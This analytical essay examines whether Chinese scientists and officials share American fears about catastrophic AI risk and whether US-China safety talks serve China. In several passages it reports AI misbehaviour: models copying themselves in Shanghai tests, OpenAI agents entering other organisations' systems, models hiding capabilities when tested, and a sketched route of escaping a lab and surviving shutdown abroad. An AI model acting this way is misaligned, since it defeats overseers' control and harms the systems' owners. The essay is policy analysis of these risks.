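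The framework is only guidance, though it may shape later rules. Wen Yuheng, an AI law specialist at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use it as a benchmark. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the previous edition could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. The framework is therefore better evidence of which risks Chinese officials think plausible than of what they are willing to require of companies.

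### Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen

Zeng Yi has given some of the starkest warnings of any Chinese scientist. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, and that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". In a March 2024 interview, he said that a superintelligent system would see humans as humans see ants. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that has long warned of existential risk, collects his statements.

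By April 2026 Zeng was making a more careful argument. On a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said that nobody has scientific evidence or a practical method for keeping superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. This is easier to defend than a prediction of extinction, because developers would have to show that such a system is safe. It also proves less, because the danger could be small or large even if nobody can prove safety. Zeng's group has also moved towards measurement. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), on which he is the last-named author, is a framework for evaluating frontier risks, written entirely by researchers at Chinese institutions.

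Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research laboratory. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces his interest to 2015, when he wrote about a machine "superbrain" and was mostly hopeful. In 2021 he and six co-authors published one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks. In 2023 he signed a call for a pause, but in a mid-2025 interview he said that the right response to risk was to speed up defences. He argued that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp. Huang's position shows that a Chinese scientist can accept the danger without supporting a slowdown. The essay notes that his academy has not produced much safety research.

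Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Laboratory and co-wrote its 2026 update. He is known for the "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a line plotting one against the other rises at 45 degrees. More recently he has urged developers to build safety in from the start instead of adding it to a finished model. The essay questions how far the laboratory has done this, and finds that the training of SafeWork-R1, its main example, does not obviously differ from the way frontier models are usually trained. It rates the laboratory's work on testing for dangerous capabilities much higher.

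The essay argues that such statements are probably not meant to reassure foreigners, because most of its sources are in Chinese and many are speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences. It also warns that prudent Chinese experts avoid contradicting the Communist Party and can speak most freely before the leadership has settled on a view. By that reasoning, older statements reveal more about what experts think, because a scientist who warned of loss of control after Xi did so in July 2026 could simply have been following him.

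### Statements signed with Western scientists

The best-known joint statements date from 2023. Huang and Zeng both signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, that called for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. Zeng also signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, another American organisation, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

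These signatures show that leading Chinese scientists, who could judge the technical claims, did not think the danger was an American invention. But American organisations drafted both texts, so someone who holds version A can treat the signatures as a sign of American influence. Signatures are also testimony, and people who sign the same text do not each provide a separate piece of evidence.

Joint scientific assessments have a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI among its contributors, alongside researchers from British and American institutions. In *China-US launch AI dialogue*, Concordia summarises a Chinese article from the spring of 2026 that cites the International AI Safety Report on the speed of AI progress and gives Mythos as an example. The article warns of nuclear, biological, financial and other dangers from loss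 of control. Although the article is Chinese, its evidence on these points is an international report and an American model, so treating it as separate confirmation of the report would count the same evidence twice.

### Borrowed framings

Critics can fairly point out that Chinese researchers took many of their ideas from the West. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), the paper that introduced Zhou's principle, describes the yellow line as a way to "complement and extend" existing safety policies and gives Anthropic's as the example. Zhou first presented the principle soon after METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, published a similar graph. Shanghai AI Laboratory ran some of its tests with software from the British AI Security Institute, and in 2026 it cited METR's measurements of AI progress as one reason for an update. A Chinese safety report whose authors included people from two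 ministries also drew on German research into bypassing model safeguards, as discussed in *ChinAI #343*, an issue of a translation newsletter.

A leading Chinese laboratory developed its warning thresholds partly from Anthropic's policy. This link is especially awkward because Yuyuan Tantian accused Anthropic of trying to make its own "safety boundary" the global default.

Western researchers may have been the first to ask whether a model would copy itself, but the Shanghai team reached its own answer by running the models and recording how often they copied themselves. The objection is stronger against the zones than against the measurements. Whether most models belong in the yellow zone for persuasion depends on where the laboratory draws the line, and someone who distrusts Anthropic's idea of a threshold can reject the label while accepting the score. A team that starts from a Western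 list of risks may also miss others that matter more in China.

### Whether runaway self-improvement is near

Another objection is that Chinese developers do not share the fear behind the most urgent American warnings. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that leading American companies concentrate on recursive self-improvement and believe a runaway "takeoff" might be close. Chinese companies also work on self-improvement, but they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, and according to Chan they think the takeoff is still a long way off. He adds that Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and that they worry more about social and political harms, such as deepfakes of leaders or chatbots that create psychological dependence.

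Other evidence supports him. Geopolitechs found that people in Chinese industry were still focused mainly on chip restrictions, model filings, content rules and copyright. The state-affiliated think tank that tested coding models accepted that AGI could escape human control, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term. Huang forecast in 2024 that machines able to do anything humans can do were 20 years away.

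Opinion may be shifting, though. TC260 published its warning about self-improvement in the same week that Chan's article appeared in the Indian newspaper Business Standard. Tsinghua CISS notes that Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of the developer Z.ai, have begun to discuss AGI and safety evaluation in public. An executive can discuss AGI without expecting it imminently, so a clearer sign is that Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek expects AI to soon match him as a programmer. Chan himself mentions a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration who warned of "extreme loss of control" and cited the American incidents.

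If Chan is right about the cause, Chinese companies judge how far off takeoff is partly by their own supply of chips. Their scepticism would then be a poor guide to what better-supplied American laboratories might soon build. American chip controls would also have made American warnings harder for Chinese engineers to believe.

### What independent evidence would look like

To persuade someone who holds version A, a Chinese team would have to run the models itself and publish enough detail for a doubter to repeat the work. A harmless model should also be able to pass the test. Ideally the team would gain nothing from alarm, but safety laboratories everywhere attract more money and attention when people are worried. For this purpose, it is enough that the team has no interest in slowing China down.

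Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests come closest to evidence that a sceptic could check. The researchers published the instructions and sample command logs from the self-replication test, and 13 of the 18 models they tested in 2025 were open-weight, so a sceptical engineer with enough hardware could download the same models and repeat the test. A successful repeat by a Chinese group outside the safety field would strengthen the case more than another report from the same laboratory. Concordia's monitoring adds less support than it first appears to, because it uses a risk framework that Concordia and the laboratory wrote together.

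The tests support some warnings much better than others. Chinese researchers have measured persuasion, dishonesty and self-copying for themselves, and for biological and chemical risks the Shanghai team could not rule out that most models had reached the warning zone. These results are enough to refute the claim that Americans invented the whole subject. On extinction and runaway self-improvement, Chinese sources offer mostly argument, expert opinion and reports of incidents in American systems. The Chinese test results are still compatible with a narrower form of version A, in which the danger is real but American companies exaggerate how close the worst of it is.

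## The reply that China has its own reasons to talk

People who hold version B of the containment charge object to how Americans use the danger, not to the claim that it exists, so laboratory results do little to persuade them. The proponents who answer them argue that China gains from talks even if Washington's motives are mixed, because the harm would reach China too and because other countries will write the rules without China if it stays away. They mostly don't try to prove that Washington is sincere.

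Some proponents answer the charge directly, conceding that American policy gives grounds for suspicion and arguing for talks anyway. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that Washington wants to discuss shared risks but increasingly treats Chinese frontier AI as a strategic threat and keeps expanding sanctions and export controls. She still thinks the talks should go ahead, with modest aims. Fu (2025), in *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together*, complained of "consistent US efforts to block China's technological progress" but argued that the two countries could keep AI under control if they cooperated.

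Cai Cuihong makes a related case to Chinese academic readers. In *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?*, she asks whether AI changes the "Thucydides trap", the theory that a rising power and an established one tend to drift into war. She thinks AI sharpens the rivalry between China and the United States but also ties them together through supply chains, common risks and communities of engineers. She advises China to accumulate a lasting advantage by building up its own technology, taking part in global governance and deepening cooperation, none of which requires trusting the United States.

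### How much good faith the reply needs

An invented example shows how China could sensibly accept a proposal that it thinks is probably insincere. The numbers are purely illustrative and do not come from any of the proponents. Let p be the chance that an American proposal is in good faith, B what China gains if it is, and C what China loses if it is not, for instance by slowing a company down for nothing. If China refuses, it gains and loses nothing. Accepting is then worth pB − (1 − p)C on average, which is above zero when

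p > C / (B + C)

If B and C are both 10, the threshold is 0.5, so China should accept only if it thinks good faith is more likely than not. If C is 1 instead, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 0.09, so China should accept even if it puts the chance of bad faith at nine in ten.

A Chinese official can therefore support talks while still distrusting Washington, as long as he believes the possible gain is large compared with the possible loss. Narrow agreements can reduce the possible loss. The argument from shared harm is that the possible gain is large.

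The argument about rules is that refusing to talk may also harm China, which the example leaves out. If D is the size of that harm, the threshold becomes (C − D) / (B + C), and with B and C at 10 and D at 4 it drops from 0.5 to 0.3. But D counts only if China could prevent the harm by taking part. If the Americans would write the same rules with a Chinese delegation in the room, staying away does China no extra harm.

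The example simplifies in other ways too. Good faith can be partial, because American officials who want a deal on accidents may work beside others who want to slow China down. An insincere negotiator would also try to make a proposal's downside look small, so a low estimate of C deserves some suspicion. Governments meet repeatedly and can walk out after a bad first round, which makes a trial less risky than a single irreversible choice. An average can also hide a small chance of a very large loss, which a cautious government might refuse to risk at almost any odds.

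### How harm could reach China

Criminals and terrorists are the easiest case for cooperation, because both governments regard them as enemies. Xiao said in May 2026 that AI lowers the skill needed for sophisticated cyberattacks, speeds up the search for software flaws, and could give small groups or even individuals biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. An attacker could use an American or a Chinese model against targets in either country. Li (2026) points out in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* that Mythos could find and exploit software vulnerabilities without human help. Flaws in widely used software affect China too, and a pathogen would cross borders whichever country's model had helped to design it.

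In the English version of Xiao's September article, her first category of risk is misuse by non-state actors. The Chinese translation has only "misuse of AI technology" (人工智能技术的滥用), which could include misuse by a government. This may be a translator's shortcut, since the passage goes on to discuss terrorists and criminals. But the broader phrase would also cover an American intelligence agency misusing a model like Mythos, which a Chinese official may fear more than a criminal gang with one. The argument from shared harm cannot address that danger, because the two governments' interests conflict on it.

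The response to a malfunction could do more harm than the malfunction itself. In Xiao's account, an AI system issues a false warning, misclassifies something or carries out a cyber action that nobody intended. The other government sees what looks like an attack and has little time or information to find out otherwise. It retaliates, and an accident becomes a security crisis. Suppose OpenAI's agents had entered a Chinese ministry's network in 2026 instead of an Australian government portal. Officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion by an American company, and they might have taken any assurance that the agents had acted on their own as an excuse.

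This argument becomes stronger as suspicion grows. Someone who thinks Washington is hostile is more likely to mistake an accident for an attack. He therefore has more to gain from a channel through which the Americans can explain what happened, although he is also less likely to believe the explanation.

In a July interview with People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper, Xue Lan ranked loss of control as a greater danger than misuse or AI's wider effects on society (translated in Pekingnology, 2026). He said that AI improving itself without human engineers is a stage "that must be avoided", because nobody could know how capable it might become. Three months earlier, he had joined Zeng Yi by video on Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on Capitol Hill, where he argued that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe", according to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two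 Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

The remark leaves out how the danger would cross borders. The most likely route is the internet. A system that could break out of a laboratory's test environment might also break into servers abroad, copy itself there and keep running after its developer had shut down the original. Parts of this sequence have happened separately. OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' systems, and models in the Shanghai tests copied themselves within one cluster. Neither case comes close to a system escaping and surviving in another country, so there is much less evidence for this route than for the danger from criminals.

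The most authoritative Chinese text on shared harm is probably CICIR's *The Great Changes in the World* (2026), because CICIR is affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. A research group at its Institute of American Studies published the essay on 13 May, the day Trump's visit to Beijing began. The researchers are critical of American policy and, citing the American foreign policy scholar Richard Haass, say that the United States has begun to turn away from the international order it built. They describe relations between the two countries as a "strategic stalemate" and argue for coexistence because changes of international order have often brought war.

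The CICIR group treats AI as one of the areas where China and the United States need "constructive strategic stability". According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, its members believe that only these two countries have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world towards effective rules. Status is therefore a further reason for China to talk, since a dialogue between two leading powers confirms that China is one of them. So CICIR's enthusiasm for talks reflects more than how dangerous its researchers think AI is.

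Xiao and the CICIR group both draw on the International AI Safety Report for their account of the risks, and add their own explanation of why those risks matter to China. Sun Chenghao put the argument most briefly in an article for Tsinghua CISS, suggesting that the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" instead of technological competitors.

### A lag of seven or eight months

The gap between Chinese and American models helps determine whose problem the danger is. In spring 2026, the American government's evaluators estimated the gap at about eight months, and Epoch AI estimated it at about seven. These estimates measure different things. The government's compares one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, with the American frontier, while Epoch's is an average, so any single release affects it less.

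Xiao gives a less precise indication of the lag, describing a sense of shock in Silicon Valley at how close Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come to American models. People in Washington were soon debating whether Chinese companies had distilled American models to get there. If they had, the lag would partly reflect how quickly models can be copied. This hardly matters for safety, since a dangerous capability is just as dangerous when it has been copied.

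Anthropic disclosed Mythos in April 2026. If the lag stayed at seven or eight months, a Chinese developer would reach the same general level in November or December. This estimate is rough, partly because Mythos caused alarm for its skill at hacking, and a model can be stronger in one field than in others. Still, a lag this short means a danger first seen in an American laboratory could come from a Chinese model within a year. If that model is open-weight, its developer won't be able to recall it once people have downloaded it.

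Singer, Elmgren and Guest add in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that some risks could appear first in a Chinese laboratory. They think Chinese leaders might find an accident there more troublesome than one involving a foreign product, because China already blocks ordinary citizens from using many foreign services.

A short lag between American and Chinese models makes it hard to dismiss the danger as an American problem. But it also weakens the case for talks, because Beijing can regulate DeepSeek and Moonshot without asking Washington. Washington can still share what American laboratories learn first. If they meet a problem seven months before Chinese laboratories do, a Chinese regulator who hears about it promptly has seven months to prepare. The United States might withhold the most useful details, though, because explaining how a model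 broke out of its test environment could also help China build a more capable one.

### Whether talks would reduce the danger

China can face a risk without gaining anything from discussing it with the United States. Xue told the Sanders panel that international efforts on AI had been fragmented and not very effective because the risks are uncertain, the technology changes faster than the rules, and geopolitics keeps the main AI countries apart. Talks between Beijing and Washington could ease the geopolitical problem and perhaps reduce some of the uncertainty, but they would not slow the technology.

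The danger from non-state actors shows how a common interest can lead to unequal obligations. Bessent's protocol was meant to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get ahold of these models", as quoted in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026). A company that keeps its weights private, as the leading American developers generally do with their best models, could meet that standard by guarding its servers and screening its customers. A company that publishes its weights would have to stop publishing those of its most capable models. The same rule would therefore restrict Chinese developers more, as a person who holds version B would expect. China might still want such a rule, but a shared fear of terrorists doesn't by itself answer the charge of containment.

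An American proposal can also be sincere but achieve nothing. Suppose only one sincere proposal in five would reduce the danger. In the invented example, the expected value of B then falls from 10 to 2. With C at 1, the threshold rises from about 0.09 to 0.33, so China would need much more confidence in American good faith before accepting.

Xiao believes the main obstacles are political, because experts from both countries already discuss the technical questions in Track II meetings. Some support for this comes from three American researchers and policy practitioners who spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 discussing loss of control. They reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* that they had found a basis for structured dialogue. Their optimism isn't surprising, since they had gone to China to make the case on that risk.

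Official talks also suffer from what Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and specialist groups know the most about frontier AI, but governments have the power to make policy and handle national crises. Officials who meet without the specialists may agree on a text that nobody knows how to carry out. Xiao also asked governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington's chip rule of 16 November went against that advice, because a dialogue session was due the same month.

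Talks are most clearly useful when one government might mistake the other's AI malfunction for a deliberate act, because the harm then comes from not knowing what the other is doing. Xiao proposes starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. A call between them could stop a government from retaliating against an accident, though it would not prevent a criminal from using a model he has already downloaded.

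### San Francisco and the founding of CnAISDA

Proponents who worry about rules can point to the San Francisco meeting of AI safety institutes in late 2024, which the United States held without China. These institutes are government-backed bodies that work to reduce AI risks. Britain and the United States announced the first ones in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, which China attended. By the following year, the American institute was chairing an international network, and Washington had committed $11 million to it.

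American policy was one obstacle to Chinese participation, and another was that China had no official institute to send. Singer and colleagues write that in 2024 several groups seemed to be bidding for the role, new institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and people set up websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute. In July the Communist Party's leaders endorsed the goal of an AI safety supervision system. In September Zeng Yi mentioned a Chinese research network on a slide at the United Nations, but months then passed without an official announcement.

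The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. It is a coalition of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University, and Fu Ying said it had government support. She said China chose a network over a single institute so that everyone working on the subject could take part. The association's Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of the English.

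In mid-2025, CnAISDA did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget, while Britain's institute had more than 100 employees and £50 million a year. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* predicted that CnAISDA would mainly represent China in dealings with foreign institutes, and called it unlikely to test models itself in the short term. That is enough for the argument about rules, because CnAISDA's founders wanted China to have someone to send to meetings, which a coalition without laboratories can provide.

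The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris also bears on version B. It calls for a global ability to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models" and for early warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text uses 遏制, the usual word for containment, to describe what should happen to dangerous models. Fifteen months later, Bessent announced a similar aim. Limiting the spread of dangerous models is therefore not only an American demand. However, the document gives the United Nations the central role in consultations, and that passage does not specify which models count as dangerous.

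By the time China had something like an institute of its own, the United States was losing interest in the network. Trump had cancelled Biden's main order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025, and the American institute's director resigned soon afterwards. About a third of the network's money was due to come through the US Agency for International Development, which the administration largely dismantled. In June the American government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but kept many of its functions. China probably lost less by missing the San Francisco meeting than Chinese experts might have feared at the time.

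American restrictions also limited what CnAISDA could do. The Commerce Department had put one of CnAISDA's members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organisations. An American institute that wanted to work with CnAISDA would have had to consider whether US rules allowed it.

### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio in Paris

Fu Ying spoke in Paris on 10 February 2025 beside Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the first International AI Safety Report. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, she thanked him for the "very, very long" document. The Chinese version was about 400 pages, and she had not finished reading it. She also teased him about the name of the AI Safety Institute.

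Their main disagreement was about open-source models. Fu argued that people can find and fix problems more easily when they can see how a model works, and that the big companies' secrecy makes others nervous. Bengio replied that openness also lets criminals misuse the technology, but conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, published that week, Fu acknowledged that open-source development carries risks but defended it as consistent with a Chinese belief in developing AI to benefit people.

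Each of them had a point, since releasing a model publicly makes it easier both to inspect and to misuse. Chinese companies mostly favour open-source development, as Fu noted, so an international rule against releasing the most capable open models would affect them more than their American competitors. If experts who share Bengio's view wrote that rule without Chinese participants, there might be nobody to argue for the benefits of openness. In 2026 Xiao and the CICIR group used the International AI Safety Report as evidence of risk. A Chinese negotiator can accept the report's account of the dangers and still dispute what governments should do about open models, but only if China takes part in the discussion.

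Fu named geopolitical interference as a third level of concern about AI safety, after the risks of using AI and those of developing it. If countries stayed at odds, she said, the probability of "the machine winning" would be high, in the South China Morning Post's translation. She traced this idea to 2019, when Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, attended a discussion on AI safety in Beijing. The discussion took place three years before the October 2022 chip controls, so she did not invent the argument to make those controls easier for China to accept. She was still urging cooperation on catastrophic risk in Munich in February 2026.

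### Whether a seat gives China influence

Washington has been open about wanting to write the rules. After the Sanders panel, Bessent posted that the real danger to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". People who hold version B can cite this as a clear admission. Proponents of talks can cite the same sentence as a reason for China to attend, because its absence would make Bessent's goal easier to reach. The panel also drew an American accusation that resembles the containment charge. Fox News reported that critics faulted Sanders for his contacts with Chinese governance officials and for supporting policies that they said could slow American AI.

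Even Americans who favour cooperation often want to keep their lead. China Books Review's *Before parity* recommends, in its subtitle, a strategy of "restrained advantage and conditional cooperation" after Mythos. If Chinese negotiators accept an invitation on those terms, the Americans may already have chosen the conditions.

By joining talks, China could make American rules look like joint ones. The September disagreement over the term "super intelligence" was harmless, but it shows that Washington can announce that China accepted a phrase even when China keeps it out of its own text. A similar claim about a technical standard could do more damage. An American official could tell other governments that China had endorsed a test that Chinese models were more likely to fail.

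Safety promises seem easier to accept in China when a Chinese body has written them. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, developers from several countries pledged to set thresholds at which a model's risks would require safeguards. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese signatory at the time, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined in Paris the following February. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic set of commitments issued by an industry alliance that China's industry ministry guides. The comparison is imperfect, because the two texts differ and companies have obvious reasons to follow their own ministry.

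China could also try to lead without the United States. It launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026, and People's Daily reported that 29 countries, most of them from the Global South, had responded to the initiative. Xue told the newspaper that there was little reason to expect more from the United States for now, and that this made Chinese leadership more important. If China can write its own rules, the argument that staying out of talks lets others write them is weaker. However, Xue also said that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to develop frontier models. An organisation without the United States can help other countries use AI, but it has no obvious way to restrain the American laboratories whose accidents could affect China.

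In a two-sided dialogue, China can at least refuse to sign, which gives it more influence than it would have as one member of a large network. But it has to know what it wants. Xiao complained in September that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda or specific objectives for the renewed dialogue, and that the United States was therefore shaping many of the proposed topics.

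## Tests that separate a shared-risk proposal from pressure

Chinese scholars have gone further than their government in writing down what an AI dialogue should and shouldn't cover. The most complete attempt is Cai Cuihong's *Shared safety responsibility* (2026), an article China Daily published on 14 May while Trump was in Beijing. It bases cooperation on the principles of reciprocity, boundaries and openness.

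She presents these as conditions for good guardrails and doesn't claim they reveal anyone's motives. They help answer version B of the containment charge by making motives matter less. A Chinese official who can only guess what the Americans intend can still read a proposal's terms to see who will write the rules and whom they will bind.

### Reciprocity, boundaries and openness

Cai cites Stanford University's count of notable AI models in 2025, 59 of them American and 35 Chinese, and argues that the United States is using its technical lead to gain power over the rules. For her, reciprocity therefore covers who writes a standard as well as who obeys it. She wants the two countries to exchange views on how to classify risks, report incidents, evaluate models and red-team them (attack them on purpose to find weaknesses). China can also support shared terms for risks and compatible formats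 for test results.

Cai then says China can't accept one country's own test results as an international standard, or safety evaluation as a pretext for "intrusive audits" of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters. Her first objection applies to a real practice, though she doesn't mention that the American government's evaluators tested DeepSeek V4 that spring. If the same office gave a Chinese model a poor safety score, other governments might avoid the model even though no Chinese body had any say in the test.

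The principle of boundaries limits what the talks cover. Cai's suitable topics include cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control, the protection of critical infrastructure and red lines for AI in nuclear command. She doesn't want governments to treat civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers as security problems.

A boundary can also move after both sides have agreed to it. In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview published in August by the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, Cai recalls the Biden administration's "small yard, high fence" policy, which was supposed to guard a few critical technologies strictly. The administration kept adding technologies, including chipmaking equipment, software and high-bandwidth memory. Safety talks could expand in the same way, from biological weapons to every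 model with some knowledge of biology. Cai lists topics but gives no procedure for adding more, and a suspicious negotiator would want one.

Openness means that other countries take part. Cai lists the United Nations, the International Organization for Standardization and BRICS among the bodies with a role, and says that Global South countries should help make the rules. The Chinese government uses similar language. When a reporter asked on 16 November about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to ideological lines and closed, exclusive circles, China News Service reported.

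Openness is the least useful of the three principles for detecting pressure. A hotline between Washington and Beijing excludes every other country without threatening any of them, and a standard that dozens of countries approve could still put Chinese companies at a disadvantage. Cai may recognize this, because she writes that cooperation "should" be reciprocal and bounded but only that governance "can" remain open.

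In August, according to Guancha.cn, she added that a topic generally suits cooperation if the risk crosses borders, if no country can deal with it alone, and if neither side has to open its most sensitive technology. She doubted that core model capabilities, training data, advanced chips or military uses would become a focus of cooperation soon, but she also called it most urgent to stop AI from worsening military miscalculation. These statements are compatible if the two militaries only agree on limits and keep their systems secret. For example, they could promise, without sharing any code, that a human will decide on any nuclear launch.

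### Xi Jinping on overstretching national security

In July 2026, Xi called for human control of AI and, in the same remarks, warned against "overstretching the national security concept." His foreign minister, Wang Yi, combined similar themes on 13 November. Speaking in Beijing to Americans attending a dialogue between political parties, Wang asked for more dialogue and cooperation on AI and opposed the tendency to turn too many subjects into security or political matters, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), a Vietnamese report.

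Cai's second principle is therefore close to official policy, although she published it two months before Xi's remark. This closeness makes it safer for other Chinese scholars to repeat. The principle is still hard to apply, because the two governments disagree about what national security covers and so about when the concept has been overstretched. Washington says advanced chips are central to its national security, while Beijing regards controls on them as an abuse of the concept.

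Chinese adds another difficulty because *anquan* (安全) can mean either safety or security. Xiao Qian contributed an essay to CISS's June 2026 report, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* In the Chinese edition, she calls for cooperation on AI *anquan* in her title and warns in the text against too much *anquan-hua* (安全化), or turning technology into a matter of *anquan*. An English reader sees a call for more safety and less securitisation, but in Chinese she seems to ask for both more and less *anquan*, and readers have to work out from context which meaning she intends.

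### Qi Haotian's four types

Qi Haotian, an associate professor at Peking University, starts from the risk rather than the terms of a proposal. In *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"; Qi, 2025), he argues that a single scale from competition to cooperation can't explain why two countries race in one area of AI and work together in another. He replaces that scale with two properties of a risk. Its level is how bad the consequences would be, and its identifiability is how likely people are to recognise it, for example through tests and audits. He leaves probability out of the level because it would overlap with identifiability.

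Each property can be high or low, which gives four types of relationship:

| | Higher risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier to identify** | Regulatory control: limited cooperation to prevent harm, as on nuclear command | Joint development: active cooperation, as on smart factories and farming |
| **Harder to identify** | Racing and confrontation, as on autonomous weapons | Cautious separation: little contact, as on the energy that AI consumes |

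Identifiability matters because two governments that can see the same danger can also expect each other to fear it. If neither can see the danger clearly, each starts to doubt the other's intentions or competence. Qi expects governments in the lower left of the table to strengthen their own defences, restrict technology and look for allies, even though the danger is serious for both.

Qi's scheme can explain the dispute without assuming that anyone is lying, because an honest warning about a grave danger that is hard to identify will look like a manoeuvre to the country that receives it. The scheme also covers cases where two governments disagree about how serious a risk is. If the risk is easy to identify, the government that thinks it minor wants to cooperate while the other takes precautions, and common standards become harder to reach. Qi's example is data protection, which the European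 Union takes more seriously than the United States does. The EU's highest court struck down their data-transfer agreement in 2020, and a new one followed only after Washington had strengthened its protections. If the risk is hard to identify, the disagreement causes suspicion and friction, and Qi's example is American and Russian policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

Runaway self-improvement fits the second pattern, because American and Chinese developers disagree about how near it is and nobody has a test to settle it. By Qi's reasoning, American proposals on it would look excessive in Beijing even if every American negotiator were sincere.

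Qi classifies the contest over large language models as racing and confrontation, and he writes that Washington uses export controls, pressure on Chinese companies and limits on exchange to contain (遏制) China's AI development. He directs this accusation at policy, not at warnings about risk. His paper shows that a Chinese scholar can accept a large part of the containment charge and still see room for regulatory control.

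Relationships between governments can also change type. Qi expects better technology and more data to make some risks easier to identify, so that governments caught in a race could begin to cooperate on control. If he is right, the Shanghai laboratory's tests have diplomatic value too, because if Chinese and American teams can both measure a danger, both governments can discuss it. But new capabilities can make a risk hard to identify again, as when a model detects a test and hides what it can do.

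The scheme sorts risks and relationships, so it can't distinguish an honest proposal from a dishonest one on the same subject. A negotiator can still use it to decide where to begin.

### Shared words and the order of disclosure

Other proponents have tried to design talks that neither side can easily abuse. Liu Chong of CICIR wants the two countries to agree on levels of risk and of response. They would use a common vocabulary without revealing their models' parameters, and American companies would disclose first.

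Agreed levels would limit what one government could demand of another after a minor incident. If a model had only reached a level that calls for closer monitoring, an American official couldn't use it to argue for a ban. One reason for Liu's order of disclosure is that American companies usually meet new dangers first, so they have more to report. Disclosure also puts them at some disadvantage, which a government that only wanted to slow China down would be reluctant to accept. A Chinese official who saw them disclose anyway could reasonably have more confidence in American good faith.

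Liu's demand that American companies disclose first isn't reciprocal unless Chinese companies have to follow. American companies have also disclosed a good deal already, including the break-ins by OpenAI's agents. The demand would be stronger if it set a date by which Chinese companies must do the same.

Private experts have made substantial progress on vocabulary. Tsinghua's CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held a Track II dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019. According to the CISS report, they had met 14 times by June 2026, and each side had published three reports on AI terms. Unlike the official channel, the dialogue has continued through two changes of American president.

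Clear terms protect the weaker party in a negotiation. If a text mentions "incidents" or "dangerous capabilities" without defining them, the country with more influence can decide later what they mean. Dong Ting, another researcher at CISS, is less hopeful about definitions. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025), she argues that defining AI risk has itself become an arena of international competition, in which countries and companies promote whichever account suits their interests. She thinks uncertainty makes this competition a necessary learning process, and that it could lead to better coordination. Even so, agreeing on what loss of control means won't settle whether a particular model shows signs of it. The governments' disagreement over "super intelligence" in September also suggests that they don't automatically adopt Track II vocabulary in official texts.

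### Sun Chenghao and the nuclear understanding

Sun Chenghao would build on the one promise the two governments have already made, the November 2024 understanding that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That understanding does well on Cai's tests. It requires the same of both countries, it covers a single kind of decision, and neither side has to reveal anything to accept it.

In his essay for the CISS report, Sun proposes that China and the United States extend the understanding to Britain, France and Russia, take the principle to the United Nations, and apply it to powerful conventional weapons that also serve as deterrents. He wants experts to discuss which weapons those are, possibly in Track II talks, before governments commit themselves.

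The two countries could make the principle more exact by breaking nuclear systems and possible conflicts down into separate steps of deployment and decision, then looking for the steps where AI might cause trouble. Sorting satellite images, for example, is a different step from recommending a launch. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and thinks some uses may be beneficial, so the hard part is agreeing on which uses to forbid.

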